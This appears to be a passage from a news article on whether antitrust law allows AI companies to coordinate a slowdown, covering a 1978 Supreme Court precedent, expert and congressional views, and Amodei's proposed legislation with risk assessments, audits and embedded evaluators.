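Good intentions may be a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The society argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. The AI companies could argue that they had only expressed similar opinions in public and had never made an agreement. Altman's reply could help either side, since he acted without waiting for Amodei's waiver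 but also promised to match what Anthropic did.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published answers from antitrust experts on whether AI companies needed special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could distinguish sharing information about a dangerous fault from agreeing on launch dates. American regulators gave similar guidance in 2014, saying that properly designed sharing of information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break antitrust law. But customers could still sue companies that followed the guidance.

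Congress also looked unlikely to grant an exemption. The Republican senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would give one to such powerful companies, and President Trump rejected calls to regulate AI.

A law that slowed every company would make a private agreement unnecessary. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation that would set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already advocated steps similar to his plan for evaluators. An American law could bind a founder who would never join a voluntary slowdown, but it could not slow a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek.
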